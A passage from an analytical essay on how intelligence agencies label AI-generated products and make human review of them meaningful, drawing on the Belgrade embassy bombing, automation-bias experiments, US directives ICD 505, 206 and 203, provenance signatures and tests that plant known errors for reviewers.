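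The CIA then reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Because the file contained no warning about the location, staff at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. Their database check compared the coordinates in the file with coordinates that an imagery analyst had entered for the same target, so it could not reveal the error. Tenet called this process circular. A search for embassies and other protected sites nearby found nothing because every database still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* says that nobody consulted anyone who might have recognized the building.

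One intelligence officer nearly caught the mistake. The officer had heard about the target by chance and remembered reading that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May the officer telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening found information that supported the doubt. The officer was then away on a training course. After returning to work on the afternoon of 7 May, the officer discovered that the building was on that night's target list and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they thought the officer had meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

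Human review, in the sense that matters here, requires the reviewer to see the evidence. Very little of the review before the embassy bombing met that standard, though a recipient might reasonably question the value of human review when people reviewed the target at every level and the bombing still happened. The staff who approved the target could have stopped it, but the file did not show them how weak the evidence for its location was. They needed to know that nobody had checked the method, and they assumed that someone had. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the same hearing that the accident had been avoidable and blamed a small but important failure in procedure (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*). Tenet concluded that anyone proposing a target in a city should say how confident they are in its location and what that confidence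 is based on. His conclusion supports disclosing more about how both people and machines reach their findings.

A single disaster also can't show how often review fails. Tenet testified that the allies struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days with very few errors. The Belgrade error would correspond to one of the five false reports that got past the reviewer in the invented example.

The aftermath shows that people can be held accountable for an error in a way that a machine cannot. In a message to staff a week after the bombing, the CIA (1999) acknowledged that it had misidentified the building and that the Defense Department's checks had missed the error. Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the part intelligence had played. Investigators could also ask each person what they had known and assumed, and the answers revealed the circular check.

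### A well-tested machine may beat its reviewer

Hughes and colleagues note that research in many fields since the 1950s has found that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions. If the software is better than the person checking it, human review could make the reports worse.

In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

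Their own experiment tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, respond to advice. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an adviser and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Whether it was described as a human or an AI made hardly any difference.

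In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, while Kahn and colleagues counted them as rejecting correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time. The second figure is probably too high because it includes anyone who did not change their answer, and the totals suggest that many of these cadets were already right and agreed with the AI.

Even so, reviewers will reject some true reports, and this matters more as the software improves. Suppose 98 percent of its reports are true, and the reviewer still stops three quarters of the false reports and a tenth of the true ones. Out of every 1,000 reports, the reviewer stops 15 false ones and 98 true ones. For a recipient with a threshold of 90 percent, avoiding 15 mistaken actions is worth 135 missed chances, so the review is still worthwhile. For a recipient with a threshold of 85 percent, it is worth only 85 missed chances,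 so that recipient would be better off without the reviewer.

The argument for disclosure still holds if human review sometimes makes reports worse, because it requires review to make a difference, not necessarily an improvement. If the unreviewed reports are the better ones, a recipient who cannot tell which they are will trust them too little. The objection does show that recipients should not read "no human checked this" as "this is probably wrong". The cadets were right to ask, in effect, how well tested the adviser was. The answer can go out of date, since most machine-learning models get worse as conditions change from those in the data they learned from.

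### "A human touched it" may mean very little

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because the software leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Overreliance is another problem. McMahon cites studies in which office workers with AI tools fell "asleep at the wheel" and let the tool's judgment replace their own. Wharton research described by Defense One found that people went along with an AI's answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". An analyst handled the false report about the Chinese ship from beginning to end.

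An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a false review label can do. Suppose every report is marked "reviewed by an analyst", but the analyst examined only half of them and approved the rest without checking them. If 94 percent of the examined reports and 80 percent of the unexamined ones are true, then 87 percent of all the reports are true. The reports would be just as accurate without the label, but a recipient who trusts it believes that 94 percent are true.

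This is the most serious of the three objections because it applies to every product that a person has handled, which is the great majority of them. The best reply is that a recipient needs to know what the person did, such as whether a named analyst opened the image and had the power to stop the report, or someone just corrected the spelling. Telling readers only that a person was involved may be worse than saying nothing if it persuades them to stop asking.

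A statement that nobody checked a product is much more reliable than a statement that someone did. If an agency truthfully says that nobody checked, the recipient can be sure that no analyst noticed the date on the image or wondered whether the bombers were decoys. The disclosure Whitworth described includes such a statement, along with details of the machine's part in that particular product.

### What the recipient can conclude

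A recipient who knows that a person reviewed a report can tell which track record applies to it and whom to call, but can't be sure that the report is true. In the example, 80 of the 100 unreviewed reports were right and 5 of the 77 reviewed ones were wrong. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated database as the software will probably miss the same error, as the staff checking the Belgrade target did.

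Recipients can also easily mistake review for corroboration. An analyst who confirms that an image shows six bombers has checked the software's reading of the image, but the report still rests on one image. If the aircraft are good plywood copies, the analyst and the software may both be wrong. Whitworth, an admiral with almost 36 years in targeting, told The Cipher Brief about still looking for several overlapping sources before calling an identification positive, however good the imagery is.

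Corroboration from a separate source can also make an unreviewed report more reliable. Suppose a report is 80 percent likely to be true, and a separate source, such as an intercepted radio call, also points to six bombers. If that evidence is four times as likely to appear when the bombers are there as when they are not, the chance that the report is true rises to 94 percent, the same as for the reviewed reports. The officials in the British exercise asked for this kind of corroboration unprompted, but they knew that a machine had produced the finding. Whitworth went further for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, saying that a model may need to be "humble enough" to let a person double-check it.

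## How to mark a product so that the reader sees what the machine did

NGA issues its AI-generated products in a template that carries the label "machine-generated GEOINT" and a matrix showing whether a machine exploited the image or did the dissemination. In June 2025 Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to label products this way routinely.

Software fills in the matrix, so a hurried analyst can't forget to add a label. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the software generates each label from information included in the product, so that readers can quickly understand what machines did. But a label can only include what the production system recorded. The system's log may show that an analyst opened an image and clicked "approve" four seconds later, but it won't show whether the analyst looked at the ships. If the analyst consulted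 a chatbot in another window, the log may not include that.

The spokesperson said NGA could not release a picture of the template or the full text of its disclosures. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the matrix has a line for the written text or shows that an analyst confirmed a machine's finding. Whitworth called the labeled products "100 percent machine-generated", but separating exploitation from dissemination would have little point unless people did one of the two for some of those products.

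A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it does not mention how agencies mark them. It also reports that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-enabled findings, and that Ellis, the agency's deputy director, had asked how analysts should distinguish a machine's synthesis from human judgment. If the CIA was still working on these questions, it had probably not adopted NGA's label or settled on one of its own.

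### What American rules require

The rule closest to NGA's label is a single sentence in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Under the directive, agencies must tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced" by an agency's AI, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

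The marking rule in ICD 505 covers raw data as well as finished reports, but the exceptions are wide. The directive also mostly exempts free public tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. A watermark reading "AI" would satisfy the rule whether or not an analyst had checked the product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists ICD 505 without marking it as withdrawn, though the latest date on that list is March 2025.

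A second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers sources. It dates from 2015 and does not mention AI. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original usable source. Each note gives the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the source. Analysts also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as the age of the information or the possibility of deception.

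ICD 206 applies only to types of product that agencies have put on a central list. Products on the list must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information, and a model's count of ships in a satellite image does not obviously qualify. The glossary also defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". On a literal reading, the sourcing rules do not cover a report that nobody reviewed, though an agency could argue that validating the software counts as validating the report.

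In December 2024 ODNI issued a supplement, Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which explains how to cite public and commercial information and, for the first time, AI, including machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Pangea Research, in a series on sourcing rules, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. An analyst citing a model would describe its training data and accuracy, much as they would describe a human source's access and reliability.

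A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the details to cite: the tool's name, version and relevant settings, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a port holds ten ships and the model marks eight objects, six of them ships, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. For a chatbot, the prompt is also worth citing. The standard's example, reproduced in Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the software vendor Babel Street, quotes in full a request for a report on Beijing. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said analysts could now cite a machine's "inferences or judgments or scores" and how it reached them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

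Accounts of which products the standard covers differ slightly. MeriTalk lists all-source products, products combining several kinds of intelligence, and two types of stand-alone open-source product. A retired Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to open-source reporting and all-source analysis across the community. Mason applies it to every intelligence product. Pangea Research describes requirements that vary by product, which fits the standard's subject better. In its description, a full assessment needs citations with descriptions of quality, a daily media digest needs only to identify its sources, and an internal research collection needs no formal citations.

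ICS 206-01 deals with public and commercial information, so AI that works only on secret material appears to fall outside it. An analyst who ran a ship-detection model on a picture bought from a satellite company would have to cite the model, but might not have to if the picture came from a spy satellite. ICD 505 would still call for some notice in the second case.

ICD 505 and ICD 206 do not require an agency to state whether a person checked a machine's finding, and the published accounts of ICS 206-01 mention no such requirement. An agency could therefore follow all three without telling a commander whether anyone checked the finding.

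### Three labels for one picture of a port

Suppose a satellite photographs a naval port on Monday morning. An image model marks four destroyers at the pier, where Sunday's picture showed five. An analyst, J. Ortiz, opens the image and confirms the four. A language model then writes a notice that four destroyers are in port and the fifth has put to sea, and software sends it to a fleet commander.

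The count is probably right, but nobody has checked the claim that the fifth ship sailed. It could be in a covered dry dock across the harbor.

The simplest label is a yes-or-no stamp, but either version could mislead the commander, even though both would be defensible. If the stamp is "machine-generated", the commander may doubt the count, which an analyst confirmed. A commander who sees "reviewed by an analyst" may believe that the fifth ship sailed, which no analyst checked.

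A matrix gives each step its own line:

| Step | Who or what did it | Did a person check it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and counting the ships | image model | yes: J. Ortiz, against Monday's image |
| Explaining the missing ship | language model | no |
| Writing the notice | language model | no |
| Sending the notice | software | no |

The right-hand column is the important one because without it every line would show a machine, and the commander could not tell the confirmed count from the guess about the fifth ship. Whitworth mentioned only exploitation and dissemination, but the language model made the guess between those two steps, so a matrix limited to them would have nowhere to show that nobody checked it.

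The third design is a full record of the identifiers and capture times of both images, the version of each model and its tested error rates, the exact prompt, the raw output, every later edit, and the reviewer's name. If the commander asked about the fifth destroyer, an analyst could open the record and find that the prompt had contained only two ship counts, which gave the language model no evidence that the ship had sailed. The record would be very useful for an investigation, but it could run to several pages, and few commanders would read it before acting.

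### The same designs on the report about the Chinese ship

The false report about the Chinese ship is a harder test, because an analyst was involved throughout. The matrix below uses the steps that CNN described:

| Step | Who or what did it | Did a person check it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cargo from the manifest and the intercepts | chatbot | apparently not |
| Turning the answer into a standard report | AI tool | not known |
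| Sending the report | analyst | not known |

A stamp reserved for products that no human had worked on would not have applied to this report. An "AI used" stamp would have, but it could also appear on a report whose author had only asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. The first line of the matrix shows which check was missing.

A full record would show the missing check too, but only as an empty field that a hurried officer would have to look for. It would also include the analyst's question. A chatbot may answer quite differently when asked what a ship is carrying than when asked which items on the manifest could belong to a nuclear weapons program. A reader who saw the second wording would have good reason to be suspicious of the answer.

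The designs work best together. A plain sentence at the top could read "No person has confirmed the identification of the cargo", with the matrix and a link to the full record below it. The sentence should name the unchecked claim that matters most to the decision. Software may select the wrong claim, so listing every unchecked finding is a safer default.

Getting any of this onto the ship report would have been difficult. NGA's software can log the steps it performs, but an analyst who uses a chatbot and then files a report may have to declare that use, unless the agency has linked the chatbot to the reporting system. An analyst who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of search engine may not think its use needs declaring. The reporting system could block a report until the author has filled in the matrix, but it would have to accept "not known" as an answer, or people would guess.

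### Labels that are missing, wrong or lost

Some products will never get a label, because the rules have gaps. All three documents govern the intelligence community, and a combatant command is not itself a member, so it is unclear whether they applied to the special operations analyst who wrote the ship report. ICD 206 also lets an agency send a product without full sourcing in a crisis, as long as it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days, but a boarding operation would be over long before that deadline. There is much less reason to delay a production label, since "nobody has checked this" takes seconds to write and is most useful in a rush.

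A label can also become wrong after an analyst approves a product. Suppose that after Ortiz confirms four destroyers, a new image leads the model to lower its count to three. If software updates the notice but leaves Ortiz's name in the matrix, the commander will believe that Ortiz confirmed the count of three. To prevent this, the system has to tie each check to the exact content the person examined and cancel the check when that content changes.

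The third failure, losing the label as people pass the information on, is the hardest to prevent. The port notice may become one line in a morning summary, then half a line on a slide, then a remark in a meeting. If the label has a 90 percent chance of surviving each retelling, it has about a 59 percent chance of surviving five.

If labels are often lost, readers can't rely on a missing label to mean that a human checked the report. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are unchecked and 41 percent of their labels are lost before the reports reach an official. About 88 reports then arrive without a label, and 8 of those are unchecked, so an official who assumes that a human checked every unlabeled report will be wrong about 9 percent of them. If machines come to produce 90 of every 100 reports without a check, about 47 will arrive unlabeled and 37 of those will be unchecked, so the same assumption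 will be wrong for 79 percent of them.

NGA's label, as Whitworth described it, goes only on machine-generated products, so an official could take a missing label to mean that a human checked the report. Labeling the checked reports as well would solve much of this problem, because an official who saw no label would know to ask how the report was produced.

A summary may draw on 20 reports, two of them unchecked. A warning on the front page casts doubt on the whole summary, and readers who see the same warning every morning will soon ignore it. It would be better to mark each sentence that relies on an unchecked report. American agencies already mark classification in a similar way. Under ICD 206, for example, each endnote carries its own classification marking, separate from that of the source document. An agency could likewise put "machine finding, unchecked" in brackets straight after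 the claim, so that anyone copying the whole sentence would also copy the warning. Language models now write many summaries and may drop words in brackets when shortening text, so the agency would need to test for that.

A summary that combines sources also needs a rule for when a sentence must carry the warning from an unchecked source. If one checked report and one unchecked report both state that the destroyer sailed, the writer can drop the warning only if the checked report establishes the point by itself. If an analyst wrote the "checked" report by rephrasing the machine's notice, the warning should stay. An analyst who follows ICD 206's preference for the most original source will trace the claim back to the notice and find the label.

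A label can also be lost when an agency prepares a less classified copy of a product, for instance to give to an ally. ICD 206 allows the agency to change the sourcing information in that copy or, if necessary, remove it, so an allied commander could receive the claim about the destroyer with no sign that a language model had made it. For a public release, the agency removes all the sourcing information. The words "no person checked this" make sense without naming the satellite that took the picture, so an agency could usually leave that part of the label in place.

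### How a signed record can travel with the product

Metadata is information about a file that is stored with it, such as the time a camera took a photograph. Anyone with the right software can usually edit it. A digital signature makes such edits detectable but does not prevent them.

For the port notice, software might write a record of the image, the model version and the result when the image model finishes its count. It then runs the notice and the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one character in the notice would produce a different string. The software signs the string with a private key, a secret number that only the agency's system holds. The commander's computer repeats the calculation and uses a matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed "four destroyers" to "five"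 along the way.

When Ortiz confirms the count, the system adds an entry to the record with the time and the exact content, and signs it with Ortiz's key. If an officer later puts the notice into a summary, the summary is a new file whose record links to the signed notice. An official reading the summary could follow these links back to the original image and see which claims a person had checked. An open standard called C2PA uses much the same structure for photographs and video.

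In 2015 ODNI told the American intelligence agencies to adopt, as soon as practicable, a way to give each reader access to cited material through public key infrastructure, the system of certificates that ties keys to particular people and organizations. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep the link between an AI system's inputs and outputs traceable as far as is practicable, and to enter each of their models in a central registry. A label could then refer to the registry entry and leave out the technical details.

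A full record may be more secret than the product, because the prompt shows what the agency wants to know and the list of inputs may reveal an intercept. The agency can keep the record on a more secure network and print a short code beside the claim. ICD 206 already provides for a similar arrangement, since the identifiers that the intelligence community gives its documents are unclassified and can stay in a copy after all other details of the source are removed. An officer who saw only the slide could send the code to the agency and ask what the record contained.

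The code also helps with the main weakness of signed metadata, which is that it stays with the file, not the words. The metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot, retypes a sentence or reads it aloud. A missing signature therefore means that the reader has lost track of where a claim came from, and is not evidence that the claim is false.

A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed this exact content and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the content is true. If the language model was wrong about the fifth destroyer, the signature on its notice would still be valid. If the analyst had signed the report about the Chinese ship at every stage, its claim that the cargo was nuclear would have been no more accurate. A valid signature might even have made the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike look more trustworthy. The system will also sign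 a false statement that a check took place if Ortiz clicks "approve" without opening the image, and an intruder who steals Ortiz's key can sign the same false statement.

The American missile-warning false alarms show which errors a signature could catch. In June 1980, a faulty chip corrupted the system's routine messages. If the system had signed each message before the chip corrupted it, the check would have failed at the receiving end, and the screens could have shown an error instead of an attack. The test scenario of November 1979 would have carried a valid signature. That signature would have helped only if the signed record had identified the data as a test and the warning system had checked for that label.

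## How to review machine output so that errors are caught

A label can show a commander that an analyst checked a product, but the check is worth little unless it could have found a mistake. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, already describes sound work for American analysts. Under its five standards, analysis should be objective, politically independent, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards" on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and logic. ICD 203 does not mention AI or explain how to check a product, but a reviewer can get most of a working procedure from it.

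### The review, step by step

Suppose the language model's notice about the naval port reads: "Four destroyers are in port. The fifth sailed on Sunday night and is very likely heading for a fleet exercise." The notice cites Monday's satellite image and a newspaper article. The analyst, J. Ortiz, has to decide whether to send it to the fleet commander.

Ortiz begins by splitting the notice into separate claims and tracing each to its source. The image supports the count of four, and the article may support the exercise. Neither obviously supports the Sunday-night departure. The image shows only that a ship is missing from the pier, but the language model reported that it had sailed. Under ICD 203, analysts should separate information from assumptions and judgments, and the sentence about the departure does not. In McMahon's example of a surveillance report, an AI tool should record that the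 driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street before it calls the driving evasive, so that the analyst can judge whether the word is fair.

Next, Ortiz opens both sources. The article is about last year's exercise, and Monday's image does not show the inside of the covered dry dock. Checking that the references exist would have revealed neither problem. Even when a reference is genuine, part of the text beside it may have come from somewhere else. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a German tool that gives full references with its answers. Its summaries were generally good, but further tests showed that the language model added too much from its training data. Ortiz also checks the age of each source and considers whether an adversary might have planted it.

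Ortiz then looks for independent evidence, meaning evidence that did not pass through the same model or come from the same source. A radar image of the sea outside the port or an intercepted transmission from the ship would qualify, but another answer from the chatbot or a second report that cites the first would not. The circular database check before the Belgrade bombing would have failed this test.

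The fourth step is to consider other explanations. The ship could be in the dry dock, at a different pier or hidden by cloud. Ortiz should write these down before reading any alternatives the language model offers, because seeing its list first makes it harder to think of others. Each explanation also gives Ortiz something to look for. For example, radar might find the ship at sea if it sailed, but will not if it is in the dry dock.

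Then Ortiz checks the stated likelihood. In ICD 203, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent. Ideally, the agency would have a record showing that 80 to 95 percent of the claims this tool had marked "very likely" turned out to be true. Without such a record, Ortiz can learn very little from the phrase. Similarly, an image model's score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of being right unless testing has shown that it does. ICD 203 also forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the likelihood concerns the event and the confidence level concerns the evidence.

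Finally, Ortiz approves, changes or stops the notice. Only the count is sound, so Ortiz changes the notice to "Four destroyers were at the pier on Monday morning. The fifth was not visible, and its location is unknown." Under ICD 203, the new notice should also point out the change from Sunday's, which counted five. If the main claim had failed, or Ortiz had been unable to open its source, the right decision would have been to stop the notice.

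ICD 203 lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, so a two-line notice does not need the same treatment as a long assessment. If time runs short, it makes sense to apply every review step to the claim the commander is most likely to act on, and to mark the others as unchecked.

### Standards that a false claim can meet

A language model can satisfy most of the tradecraft standards in form while the claim is false.

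| Tradecraft standard | What the language model can supply | How the claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | a tidy reference with a date and caveats | the source does not support the sentence |
| Express uncertainty | "very likely", from the approved list | nobody knows how often the tool's "very likely" claims are true |
| Separate information from judgment | a heading for each | the "information" is a hallucination |
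| Consider alternatives | two plausible alternatives | the truth is a third |
| Argue logically | a consistent argument | the argument starts from a false premise |
| Explain changes | a note that Sunday's count was five | today's count is wrong |

Two other standards cover relevance to the reader and useful graphics, and a false report can easily meet both. The ninth requires accurate judgments, which a reviewer can confirm only by checking evidence outside the report.

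This limits what software can do with the standards. The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts against them, and Lawfare points out that this places AI inside the process that turns raw reports into judgments for the president. A program that reads only the draft could detect a missing caveat or two conflicting sentences, but it would have to open the newspaper article to detect that it was a year old.

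Well-presented output may even make a reviewer less careful. In a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University warned that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The article is an argument rather than an experiment, but experiments have tested much the same concern.

### Do people catch a machine's errors?

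Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. A reviewer may show either, depending on the task and the stakes.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-recognition task that West Point cadets later took. Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after seeing advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 percent as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

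Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That may be right, but the advice was randomly correct or incorrect, so some people who changed their answer were fixing a mistake. The percentages therefore measure how readily people defer to an AI, not how often they miss its errors. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the figure for the most knowledgeable is also based on few people.

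Kahn and colleagues also looked separately at wrong advice, which is closer to the reviewer's problem. They compared their 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. (The cadets' figure of 3.9 percent is lower because it also counts rounds in which the AI was right.) The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, close to guessing. The difference in switching remained after an adjustment for practice scores. Military training might explain it, but so might familiarity with AI, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

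*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found aversion instead when it tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was most noticeable when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, gives no effect sizes.

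The Israeli result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they would catch an error, because a soldier can be reluctant to approve a strike without noticing that the building is a school. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the system deserves as much trust as the officers do.

Two small studies involved people trained in intelligence. Nitzl and colleagues gave 29 German soldiers, most or all of them students on an intelligence degree, 50 news articles and half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Those with the AI tool averaged 18.2 points and those without it 11.5. The tool clearly helped with factual questions but made no significant difference on questions that required weighing conflicting accounts. Nobody planted errors in the tool's answers, so the experiment can't show whether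 the soldiers would have found them. Three participants did stop using one feature because of mistakes such as labeling people as places, but these were obvious.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real. They were right 72 percent of the time, and half an hour of training raised that by 9 percentage points. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, so the training made them less likely to reject real images as fake. However, spotting an invented image is a different skill from spotting an invented sentence, and a test soon after training doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

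Pathology is a useful comparison because its experts also interpret images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above a threshold, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and used the AI to correct their own mistake in 29. The harmful changes were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further off.

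Experts doing familiar work may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that suited their field. Horowitz and Kahn's figures may therefore be too pessimistic for a trained analyst with enough time. But nobody has shown what happens when such an analyst reviews a language model's reports during a war. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field.

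### When a person and an AI do worse together

A reviewer who catches errors can still make the products worse overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. But they did worse, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

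The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

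Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot reliably tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to accuracy on average. More information did increase people's trust in the Israeli experiment, but people can trust a system more without becoming more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. For example, Ortiz can check a count of four ships in seconds if each ship has a box around it, but a fluent paragraph on why the fifth ship must have sailed adds reading without giving Ortiz anything to check.

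The models in these experiments are old, and the scores for particular tasks are certainly out of date. The overall pattern has held up better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials with doctors. In the latest, from 2026, AI improved diagnoses whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI still did not automatically beat AI alone. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where combining the two worked worst. Horowitz and Kahn's findings depend less on the technology, because their "AI" was only a label on advice that the researchers controlled. But people's attitudes may have changed since 2022, and the experiment can't show in which direction.

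The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. This suggests that a reviewer is more likely to improve a notice by adding something the model lacked than by second-guessing a well-tested model's count from the same picture. Ortiz, for example, might know that the port has a covered dry dock.

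### What makes a review nominal

A review is nominal when someone approves the product without a real chance of finding or stopping an error. Lack of time is the most obvious cause. If Ortiz needs 12 minutes to take a notice through all the steps, she can review 40 in an eight-hour shift. An analyst who receives 400 will have to skip something, probably opening the sources. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls the resulting habit "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted the answer. Some well-known examples of rushed approval are disputed. Early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on targets proposed by a system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong.

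A reviewer may also have no access to the sources. An analyst cleared to read a report may not be cleared to read the intercept behind it, and can then check the grammar and logic but not the claim. Sometimes even the kind of source is unclear, as in Israeli reports to senior leaders that, according to the NZ Herald, did not include how the intelligence had been derived. A reviewer who cannot check the source should record the claim as unchecked or pass it to someone who can.

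Some reviewers can see the error but lack the authority to stop the product. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target could phone the task force but could not remove the building from the list. Even reviewers who have the authority may not use it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that command climate and evaluation criteria decide whether an organization treats judgment as a duty or as friction. If a boss measures only the number of notices an analyst sends, the analyst will learn not to stop them.

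The software's design also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving a notice takes one click but rejecting it requires filling in a form, the agency is discouraging reviewers from rejecting notices that contain errors.

The last cause is that the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. Once Ortiz has read "four destroyers", it is hard to count the ships with an open mind. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a wrong AI answer if they have to decide before seeing it. The software could therefore hide the boxes until Ortiz has entered a count, then show them and prompt a second look if the two counts differ. This takes longer, so an agency might reserve it for the most important claims.

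In the experiments, the cadets, the civilians and the pathology experts all gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst who reads a finished notice lacks the protection of answering first and may well follow wrong advice more often than the participants did.

Reviewers who see only what the software reports can't catch what it leaves out. If the model never marks a fifth ship, Ortiz gets no notice of it. The War on the Rocks essay warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of what the software discarded, as well as what it reported.

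### Measuring review by planting known errors

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Staff take old products whose accuracy they now know, insert errors into some of them, and mix them all into the reviewer's normal work without identifying them. A reviewer who finds 35 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of 70 percent.

The total can hide a serious weakness, as these invented results show:

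| Planted error | Number | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection, such as a decoy labeled as a ship | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Old data presented as current | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Sentence that no source supports | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

A reviewer who is excellent with images but rarely opens a sentence's source documents should not be the only person checking a chatbot's reports.

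The test must also count how many correct products the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise distinguishes accepting wrong advice from rejecting right advice. If the test includes 200 correct notices and the reviewer rejects 20, the false-rejection rate is 10 percent.

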